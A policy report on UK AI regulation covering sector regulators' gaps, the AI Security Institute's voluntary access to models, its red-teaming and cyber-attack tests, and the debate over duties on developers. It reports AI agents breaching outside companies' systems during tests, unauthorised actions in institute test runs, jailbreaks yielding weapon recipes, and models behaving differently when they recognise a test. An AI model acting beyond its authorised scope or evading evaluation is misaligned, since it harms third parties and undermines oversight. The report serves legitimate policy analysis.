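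In July ministers were also considering compulsory breaks from chatbots for users under 18 and limits on chatbots' mental health advice, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Announces Social Media Curfews And Anti-addiction Controls*. In September Lisa Nandy, the culture and digital secretary, promised a wider package of online safety measures within twelve months. The package may cover more products and services, according to Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026). Such measures could oblige a developer to change the chatbot it offers to British teenagers, but might not apply when it sells the underlying model to an insurer.

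### Product safety and equality law

General product safety law requires producers to supply consumers with safe products, but Parliament wrote it mainly for physical goods. The maker of a talking doll must ensure the doll is safe, including the software that controls what it says. It is unclear whether a developer that only gives the toymaker online access to a model has supplied a product. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets injured people sue the maker of a faulty component as well as the maker of the finished product. However, it defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is uncertain whether software on its own counts.

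Whether equality law applies to a company depends on what it does for people or decides about them. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Human Rights Act applies only to public bodies. The Equality Act also binds private companies, so a developer that runs its own chatbot for the public must not discriminate against its users. In a case like Ms Smith's, the duty falls mainly on the employer that used the tool. The developer could be liable for knowingly helping the employer to discriminate, but that is hard to prove if the developer has never heard of the employer.

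### One defect in three products

A model might often miss corrections near the end of a long text and rely on whatever came first. A bank might use that model to summarise loan applications, a hospital supplier might build it into a diagnostic tool that reads patients' records, and a small company might build a companion chatbot on it.

The bank refuses a woman a loan because the model took her salary from an old payslip and ignored a later letter about her new job. The diagnostic tool misses a blood clot because it relied on an early note saying the scan was clear, which a radiologist corrected two days later. The chatbot helps a fifteen-year-old write a story about a boy who hurts himself. Forty messages later, the teenager says that he is the boy, and the chatbot carries on with the story.

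The bank has to put things right for its customer and stop the error from recurring, and the FCA can take action if it doesn't. To find the cause, the bank can read the developer's published documents, run its own tests and ask for whatever its contract entitles it to. If the bank has outsourced an important function, financial rules require the contract to give the bank and its regulators access to information about the outsourced work. That might include records of how the model handled the loan files. It is less clear that it would include the developer's internal tests, or that buying access to a model would count as outsourcing.

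The hospital supplier must investigate, report a serious incident to the MHRA and correct the device. The supplier needs to know more about the model than the bank does, because it must show that the whole device is safe. But the device regulations give it no general right to see how the developer trained or tested the model. If the developer refuses to share this, the supplier can test the model more thoroughly itself or buy another.

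The chatbot company may have no duty under the Online Safety Act, because the teenager was talking privately to a model. In that case Ofcom could ask for changes, as it did with SpaceXAI, but could not order them under the Act. If the app let people publish their conversations for others to read, it would be a user-to-user service, and Ofcom could require the company to protect children from harmful conversations that other users had posted. The company is a small customer on standard terms, so it would probably learn less from the developer than the bank would.

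The FCA, the MHRA and Ofcom could now each get the firm involved to act. The bank tells its staff to check the income figure on every refused application. The hospital supplier changes its tool to read the newest entries in a record first, and the chatbot company adds a separate program that looks for signs of self-harm. Each regulator can then close its case, but the model still misses late corrections. A council that starts using it the following week to summarise housing applications will have the same problem and may not be warned about it.

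None of the regulators has done its job badly. Each needed to show that a company had broken a rule the regulator enforces, and those rules placed no duty on the developer. Each also saw only part of the evidence. The FCA saw a few wrong loan decisions and the MHRA saw a missed blood clot, which look like separate problems until somebody traces both to the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

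The developer may well fix the model anyway, because it could otherwise lose three unhappy customers to other developers. In October 2026 representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they would act on warnings from UK agencies that a model was dangerous. But TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both also said their control depends on who hosts the model.

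*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers have proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let officials inspect AI companies and test their systems.

| Regime | Trigger | Party bound | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | A company carries on a regulated activity, such as consumer lending | The authorised firm | Selling a model to the firm is not a regulated activity |
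| Critical third parties | The Treasury designates a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system | The designated company | Oversight covers the resilience of services to finance, not the model's other uses |
| Medical devices | A manufacturer intends its product for a medical purpose | The device manufacturer | A general model sold without a medical purpose is not a device |
| Online safety | A service lets users share material, offers search or publishes pornography | The service provider | Private chatbots without these features can fall outside |
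| Product safety | A producer supplies a consumer product | Mainly the producer and distributors | The rules may not treat online access to a model as a product |
| Equality | An employer, service provider or public body makes a decision or provides a service | Mainly that organisation | A developer is rarely liable for a customer's discrimination |

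## How the AI Security Institute gets access to models

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models only when their developers agree. It is a team inside government with no statutory basis, though ministers have talked of giving it one.

### The promises at Bletchley and Seoul

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between then-Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. Sunak recalled the three men telling him that even they were surprised by how fast AI was developing. That November he announced the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

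The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed, is a general statement about the risks of AI. Separately, on the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. They did not settle how much notice a developer would give, what it would hand over or what would happen if it refused.

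At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess its models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set the levels themselves, and no authority can sanction a company for misjudging its own model.

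The Seoul text is weaker on outside testing than many descriptions of it suggest. Companies agreed to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and the examples include evaluations by their "home governments" and by other bodies those governments think suitable. A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. The Seoul commitments therefore gave AISI no claim of its own to test their models.

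### Agreements with individual companies

AISI relies on agreements with individual developers for access to models. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reports that the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, the first of several with leading AI companies. Agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed later that year. They were memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do and normally create no legal obligations.

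These agreements cover much more than safety. A new Sovereign AI unit, whose job was to build up Britain's AI industry, negotiated the agreement with Anthropic, and both sides hoped it would help the UK benefit economically from AI. The government was asking Anthropic to submit to tests while inviting it to help with economic growth.

*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* gave the institute its present name that same month. Kyle said its work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. The institute's work would also narrow to threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not cover bias or freedom of speech.

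### What happens in a test

A developer usually lets AISI use the model over the internet and keeps the weights on its own servers. Testers need a version close to the one the public will use when they check whether safeguards work, but they prefer one that doesn't refuse requests when they measure capabilities, because a refusal can hide what the model can do. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given AISI versions of this second kind, along with prototypes of its safeguards, and had switched off some protections for particular tests.

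The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. For example, they can observe that a model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test, but may not be able to trace this to anything in its training.

The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists the main areas of testing as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers in biology and chemistry compare a model's written laboratory procedures with those of experts who have PhDs. To test autonomy, they give models simplified versions of tasks that would be worrying in real life, such as copying themselves to other computers or speeding up AI research.

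A group known as the red team tests safeguards by trying to get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Its members write some of the attempts themselves and use software to produce thousands more. They have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They took about six hours to get past the safeguards on a recent version of ChatGPT.

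AISI tells developers directly about the weaknesses it finds in their models. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies. It publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain companies and parts of government.

Outsiders often can't tell which models AISI has tested. After Google DeepMind provided Gemini 3 to AISI before its release, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it has received, citing commercial and security sensitivities. AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow.

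Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that his committee's July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away.

### What AISI cannot do

AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, and a developer that refuses can still release the model immediately. If AISI tests a model and finds weaknesses, the developer can fix them, postpone the release or go ahead regardless. AISI cannot delay the release, set conditions for it or penalise a company that ignores its advice.

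In June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released two closely related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a peer told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute had found ways round the models' safeguards before the launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The peer said that some of these workarounds might have exposed instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches.

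The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models but neither confirmed nor denied the rest. It is unclear from the exchange how serious the weaknesses were and how many Anthropic had fixed by the launch. Red teams usually find something, so releasing a model with known flaws isn't necessarily reckless, but the decision to release was Anthropic's alone. The minister also said in her answer that sector regulators were best placed to understand AI risks in their own fields.

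Ministers can still appeal to developers in public. In a speech on 12 October, Kanishka Narayan told them, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). He also said the government would legislate wherever necessary. A month earlier, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked him in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

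### The access dispute of 2024

Not all developers kept to the Bletchley understanding at first. In the spring of 2024, press reports suggested that several of the largest had not let AISI test their models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta dealt mainly with AISI's American counterpart.

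The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern about these reports that May. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, contrary to the agreement at Bletchley, and to publish the developer's reasons. The committee did not establish for itself who had refused or why, although people often cite it as having found that companies withheld their models.

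AISI published its first test results in the same month. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* notes that they covered five models that were already public. AISI could have tested those models as an ordinary customer, but not in time to warn anyone before they launched.

By the end of 2024, the AI Security Institute was testing important models before release. Its website lists evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from November, and of OpenAI's o1, from December. The institute carried out both with its American counterpart, which partly answered the complaint about developers facing a separate test in every country. The public saw the results only after each model was on sale, four weeks after release in Claude's case.

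AISI had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That total includes openly available models, which AISI could evaluate without permission, and it does not show how often developers refused access. Developers had become more willing to cooperate, though the law still did not require it.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

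On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

AISI used two main kinds of test. The first was a set of self-contained puzzles in which the solver has to exploit a security flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the puzzles AISI rated as expert level. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them.

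The second kind shows more about real attacks, because an intruder has to carry out many steps in order. AISI built a simulated company network and divided the attack on it into 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. It estimated that a skilled person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By late May AISI had found that an OpenAI model could also complete the attack far faster than a person.

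AISI said it could not tell from these results whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended targets. AISI had told the model to attack and had given it a way into the simulated network. Nobody was defending that network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms that would have alerted a real security team. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

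Because AISI had access, the UK government did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of a model that very few outsiders could try. AISI could compare the model with its rivals on the same network and explain what the test left out. The minister told the Lords in June that officials had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, to advise companies and regulators about such models. The advice was useful because many basic precautions also make attacks by AI less effective. Anthropic had decided against a public release before AISI published anything, so the test did not cause that restriction.

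### The case for voluntary access

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told Byrne's committee in a September 2026 letter that "trusted relationships" let the institute test a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. A developer that doesn't expect a fine has less reason to hide an unfinished safeguard or an embarrassing result. If a statute listed what companies had to provide, their lawyers might advise them to provide nothing more.

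Voluntary access is also quick. AISI and a developer can agree a new kind of test in the time it takes to set up, without waiting for regulations or risking a dispute about whether the test falls within AISI's powers. New models now appear every few weeks. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI has since found that the pace is increasing. A testing programme Parliament had set out in detail in 2024 would probably be out of date by now.

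AISI's findings can lead to more changes the earlier it sees a model, because a company can retrain a safeguard much more easily before launch than after millions of people have started using the product. In return for access, developers get expert testing, some of it by people who used to work for them. This may be why companies have kept cooperating with AISI even though they are not obliged to.

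That expertise is expensive. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, compared with just over 30 in London two years earlier. The government has backed it with £360 million, apparently over several years, while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service, but many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to join.

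Because AISI's access depends on trust, publicly criticising a developer might mean not seeing that developer's next model. There is no evidence that this worry has led AISI to soften a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because it keeps much of its work private. The Ada Lovelace Institute has published a critique of the voluntary approach. In 2026, however, the more immediate threat to AISI's access came from the US government.

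### American restrictions in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and Mythos 5 to a smaller group with some of those safeguards removed. On 12 June 2026, soon after the launch, Anthropic said the US government had ordered it to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's statement.

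The order relied on export control laws, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. It was the first known use of them against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). American officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. They had heard of it from a researcher at Amazon, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Anthropic described the problem as narrow, but it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality.

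AISI had finished its tests before the launch and was not the target of the order, but the order treated its British staff like any other foreign nationals. When the US government eased the order two weeks later, it first restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 listed American organisations (Berker, 2026, *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*).

On 8 July, Byrne told Narayan that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks". Narayan did not dispute this, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He talked instead about buying more computer chips, finding more suppliers and building up British industries that other countries would need.

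### September's request and October's reversal

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting AISI test it first. It was the first Anthropic model to launch without this testing since AISI began testing the company's models before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. De Zoete told Byrne's committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

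Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the White House wanted time to secure American systems before its partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

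The request was only for a delay, but a delay can still prevent testing before release. If the American review lasts until launch day, AISI will get access to the model no earlier than the public.

It is less certain how far the request explains what happened to AISI. The American official said the policy applied to "every new frontier model", yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, perhaps after the American tests had finished. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation over Mythos 5.1, so it may have been following the request or acting for its own reasons. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed that it had withheld them. UK ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access either.

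AISI had resumed testing the newest models by 12 October, when Narayan said it was evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he credited talks with the US government and the developers, held at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, calls the outcome a reversal of American policy.

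By then Google had given Argon to a first group of trusted cyber defenders, while taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. At least some of AISI's testing therefore took place after outsiders had started using the model but before Google made it generally available. Narayan did not name the other models, and it is not publicly known whether AISI received Mythos 5.1.

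### Access that needs two permissions

To test an American model, AISI now needs the developer to agree and the US government not to object. Trust between testers and companies helps secure the developer's agreement but may have no effect on the government's position. The US government used a binding legal order in June but only a request in September, and AISI had no more right to challenge the request than the order. The Seoul commitments also let companies give priority to their home government.

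If AISI loses early access to a model, it can still pay to use the model once it is on general sale, or download it if the developer publishes the weights. But paying customers get the model with its safeguards on, and no earlier than anyone else. AISI couldn't buy access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic supplied it only to approved American partners.

A British law requiring developers to give AISI access would probably work on a reluctant company with offices and customers in the UK. It would work less well on a company that the American government had ordered not to share its model. That company might keep the model out of Britain to avoid breaking either country's law. The UK would have the least influence over a model not sold in the UK, though a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital.

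MLex reports that the Commons science committee took the American restrictions as proof that even allies could cut the UK off from critical technologies. Narayan was confident in October that AISI would be able to test the latest models. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

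## The argument for duties on developers, and the case against

AISI can warn a developer that its model is dangerous, but the developer can ignore the warning, and no UK authority has to follow it up. Critics conclude that Parliament should place legal duties on developers. Two bodies have argued this at length: the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent organisation that researches how data and AI affect society, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament.

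The Ada Lovelace Institute's demands have grown since July 2023, when it made 18 recommendations four months after the white paper. It asked ministers to explore new powers over developers and to review what was stopping regulators from enforcing existing law against foundation models. It also wanted developers of those models to report to government, and companies along the supply chain to share liability proportionately. By July 2026 it was calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harm appeared, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

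The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view that September. It concluded that UK law applies to AI mainly when a system is deployed, which leaves responsibility with the system's users rather than its designers. It called for obligations at every stage, from design to use. The two views are not fully independent, because Michael Birtwistle, the institute's associate director for law and policy, gave evidence at the inquiry's first public hearing in October 2025.

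### Who can change the model

Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that faults spread down the supply chain more in AI than in many other technologies. If a large language model tends to discriminate, the products that other companies build on it can discriminate too. Those companies can't audit the model for it and may not have the expertise to try. The developer has the training data, the weights and the results of its own tests. A customer that finds the fault can usually only work around it.

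Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist who presents a BBC podcast about AI, said machines that trace the heart's electrical activity were already suggesting diagnoses when he qualified in 1998. Doctors are still responsible for interpreting the trace, and they are trained in how the technology works and where its limits are. But some AI systems give answers that nobody can fully explain, and Fong did not know how to divide responsibility when a doctor relies on one of them.

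The deployer, however, knows things that the developer does not, such as which patients a hospital will use a tool on and what will happen to them if the tool is wrong. A fault that would be trivial in a program that recommends films could be fatal in one that recommends drug doses, so the hospital is better placed to decide how much error it can accept. Deployers can also use their buying power. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, told the same hearing that a buyer could refuse to purchase a tool unless the developer met certain requirements. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can also change the model by retraining it.

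These are good reasons to keep duties on deployers, but they do not show that developers should have none. A large bank may be able to negotiate with a developer, but a start-up on standard terms probably can't. Kiden thought responsibility could be assigned at each phase of a system's life but said this was not happening.

The courts may not make up for the limits of regulators' remits. The law firm Walker Morris expects careless users of AI, and developers of narrowly targeted applications, to be liable in negligence for harm they could have foreseen. It thinks foundation model developers are unlikely to be liable for harm from uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. A company that puts a general-purpose model to a new use may therefore have nobody to share the cost with if that use causes harm.

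### One rule or many

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2023 that Britain's fragmented rules raise the cost of compliance and discourage businesses from adopting AI. A duty on the developer could reduce that cost. Suppose 2,000 companies build products on one model and each spends £5,000 checking it for the same fault. Together they spend £10 million, and any company that skips the check may never learn of the fault. The developer could run the check once, tell all its customers and correct the model.

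Opponents doubt that one rule could replace many. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single body for every sector risks a one-size-fits-all approach and could lack specialist knowledge of fields such as healthcare and legal services. They also point out that developers keep updating AI software, so it never reaches a final version. If every update needed a new check, a developer could spend much of the year waiting for approval to fix errors.

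Lord Harper, who belonged to the Conservative government that produced the white paper, also opposed a single AI regulator in a debate in June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles and balance those principles against their duties on growth and innovation.

A check by the developer also would not replace most of a deployer's work. The supplier of a tool that reads X-rays would still have to show that it works on X-rays. In the example above, the 2,000 companies would save money only on faults that matter to all of them. The saving is therefore most plausible for information that every customer needs, such as the developer's tests and their results, and least plausible for how well the model does a particular job. The Joint Committee on Human Rights allowed for this by proposing duties that vary with a company's role in the supply chain and the gravity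 of the risk, with fewer requirements for low-risk systems.

The institute also expects regulation to help business by making people more comfortable with AI. In its 2023 survey, 62% of people in Britain said laws and regulations would do this. Birtwistle told the committee that the figure had risen to 72% two years later. Parker (2025) argues in *Great (public) expectations* that the public will have confidence in AI only if it is "safe before sale".

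The surveys show that regulation is popular, but not that people would use AI more if Parliament passed a law. Respondents also differed on who should be responsible for safety. In 2023 an independent regulator was the most common choice overall, at 41%, but 43% of people aged 18 to 24 chose the companies.

### Harm before there is a customer

A developer may train a model and use it inside the company for months before anyone else can buy it. If the model damages another organisation's computers during that time, there is no bank, hospital or other deployer for a sector regulator to hold responsible. Birtwistle said very few UK rules apply to developing, hosting, selling or fine-tuning AI (training it further for a particular purpose), except in safety fields such as medicine. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the same gap.

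Ministers reply that existing law already binds developers. Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that developers are subject to data protection and equality law, and that their liability is the same whether they use AI or a much simpler statistical method.

Some older laws can also apply to testing. A developer whose experiment damages a neighbour's computers might face a negligence claim, and the damage would be easier to foresee than misuse by a distant customer. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people outside the company from risks to their health or safety, so far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can prohibit work that carries a risk of serious personal injury. These powers would arguably cover a London laboratory testing a model that could help someone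 make a biological weapon.

That argument would be difficult to make in practice. An inspector would have to link a particular activity in Britain to a risk of injury, and would need considerable expertise to judge what the model could do. The 1974 Act would not help if the model only stole files. Because of the Act, however, it is too broad to claim that no existing law applies to training and testing. A more accurate criticism is that the laws that do apply do not specify how securely developers must isolate a dangerous model, or when they must inform an authority that they have lost control of one.

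### Medicine or the internet

At the same hearing in February, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system if they identified significant risks in its design and development. He gave one example, the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decision-making. He said that in most other areas, regulators check compliance with the law after a company has released its product.

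His example does not answer the question. Under the Act, a company that makes significant decisions about people entirely by computer must tell them so and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A lender that ignored these rules would break the law, but it would not need a regulator's permission before using the system. Nor would the rules stop a developer from releasing the model the lender used. Narayan did not disagree when Chakrabarti later told him that the three regulators she had questioned, Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC, all lacked the power to approve or refuse a new AI product.

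She had compared AI to medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet", but he said the UK had built up AISI, which could assess models before release and help developers reduce the risks. He thought this, combined with enforcement afterwards, was an appropriate starting point.

Medicines are easier to approve than general-purpose models. A drug's manufacturer specifies the disease, the dose and the patients, and a trial can then show whether the drug does those patients more good than harm. Nobody could run such a trial for everything people might do with a chatbot. An authority that had to declare a chatbot safe for all purposes would probably either approve it without good evidence or delay it indefinitely. If the authority instead regulated the use of chatbots to recommend drug doses, it would know what to measure.

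But no single company designed the internet, tested it and chose its launch date, whereas Anthropic did all of this with Fable 5. AISI has also shown that testers can check a model for a few dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, without predicting every use of it. Parliament could limit prior approval to those capabilities. The authority would still have to decide how much danger to accept, which is difficult, but it would not have to assess the model's other capabilities.

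In October, Fong had also compared AI to electricity, nuclear energy and the internal combustion engine, all general-purpose technologies that needed regulation, when he spoke to the committee. He traced today's strict controls on medicines to the thalidomide disaster of the 1950s and early 1960s. Governments have usually let a technology spread and made rules once the damage was obvious. Fong thought AI reached people faster and more directly than earlier technologies, but he did not know whether it was different enough to need rules in advance.

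### Rules for specific harms

Narayan also told the committee that the government regulates better when it can name the specific harm. The new offence covering generators of child sexual abuse images supports his point. The Crime and Policing Act describes what people must not make or supply, so a court can decide whether someone has broken the law, and companies with no such product can ignore the offence. A general duty to make AI safe would leave developers and regulators arguing over what "safe" means.

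This method depends on someone finding the gaps. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan about a gap analysis that her committee's predecessor had requested in 2023. He had not seen an analysis that covered all of AI. He pointed to the chatbot gap in online safety, but did not know whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps in their own fields.

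A department is unlikely to look for a harm that it doesn't consider its responsibility. For example, a model that can find security flaws in almost any software endangers banks, hospitals and power stations equally. Even if each regulator wrote rules for its own firms, the developer could still be free to release the model.

The people harmed may also struggle to use existing laws. When Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative member, asked about redress, Narayan mentioned claims in contract and tort (the area of law that includes negligence) and complaints to the ICO and Ofcom. He worried that automation would help offenders faster than it helped those trying to stop them.

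Birtwistle had told the committee that people could rarely get redress in practice. According to a legal analysis that his institute commissioned, the ways to exercise data and human rights would not work for most people in most cases and were very expensive to try. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* reports that another of the institute's studies concluded that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants.

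The institute campaigns for regulation, and "no meaningful protection" seems too sweeping because the ICO and the CMA can both fine a chatbot's developer. Its claim is better supported for individuals. Fong told the committee about a Norwegian who asked a language model about himself. The answer had his town right and his children's ages roughly right, but it included the false claim that he had murdered two of them. The company did little when he complained, so he took legal action. Fong could not say how the case would end.

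### Findings without powers

The institute's July 2026 report described a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. It said AISI had world-class technical ability but was disconnected from any regulatory action. According to The Indian Express, a New York Times journalist watched four AISI experts get a chatbot to give them a recipe for anthrax. If the chatbot's developer had decided not to fix that weakness, no UK authority clearly had the power to require a fix.

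Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider AISI highly effective and credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. The head of AISI's red team says developers act on its findings. They have good commercial reasons to, since a chatbot that gives out weapon recipes could drive customers away. The peer's complaint about the launch of Fable 5 came closest to describing a developer disregarding a serious finding, and the minister did not confirm that account. But AISI keeps much of its work private, so outsiders would probably not hear of such a case.

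New powers could also make the testing worse. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its status as a trusted and independent technical body. A developer would also have more reason to challenge a test if a bad result could block its launch.

Creating a separate regulator, as the Commons committee also proposes, would only partly solve this. The regulator would need good technical evidence, and AISI would be the obvious source. If developers expected AISI to pass on its results, they might be just as guarded with AISI as with the regulator. A legal right to test models would reduce this problem, because AISI would depend less on what developers chose to show it, but it would still need their help to interpret some results.

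In February, Onwurah asked Narayan whether he planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan replied that he had seen no reason to think changing AISI's design would improve its access, which he called "unparalleled globally", but he promised to keep the question under review. His answer was reasonable then, but it looked weaker in September, after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access.

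### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models was for internal use only.

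eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of its own tests between 25 and 28 July. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no harm in the outside world.

Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that the Joint Committee cited the OpenAI incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions and spread harm rapidly. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents involved no separate deployer. The developers chose the models, ran the tests and were the only companies that could have prevented what happened.

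The ICO responded in August that it regularly engaged with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as part of its supervision and was "monitoring developments closely", according to ITPro's *Reports*. It did not announce a formal investigation in that statement.

The ICO's powers depend on whether the agents obtained personal data. An organisation that suffers a breach of personal data it holds must normally tell the ICO within 72 hours, if UK law covers it and the breach puts people at risk. In these incidents that duty falls on the victim, though the developer might owe duties of its own for any personal data its agents copied. If the agents took only software, the ICO would have little to investigate.

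Hacking is already a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which the police enforce. A person commits the basic offence only if they intend to access a program or data and know they are not authorised to. A more serious offence covers people who are reckless about damaging the way a computer works, but they too must know that their act is unauthorised. An engineer who orders AI agents to attack a simulated network, and learns the next morning that they attacked a real company, did not know that the attack was unauthorised. The agents can't commit the offence because they are not people in law.

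The 1990 Act is therefore much better suited to prosecuting someone who deliberately sends an agent to break into a hospital's computers than a developer who accidentally loses control of an agent. It also generally requires a significant link with the UK, such as a suspect or a target computer there. A test that an American company ran in the United States against American computers would normally be a matter for American prosecutors.

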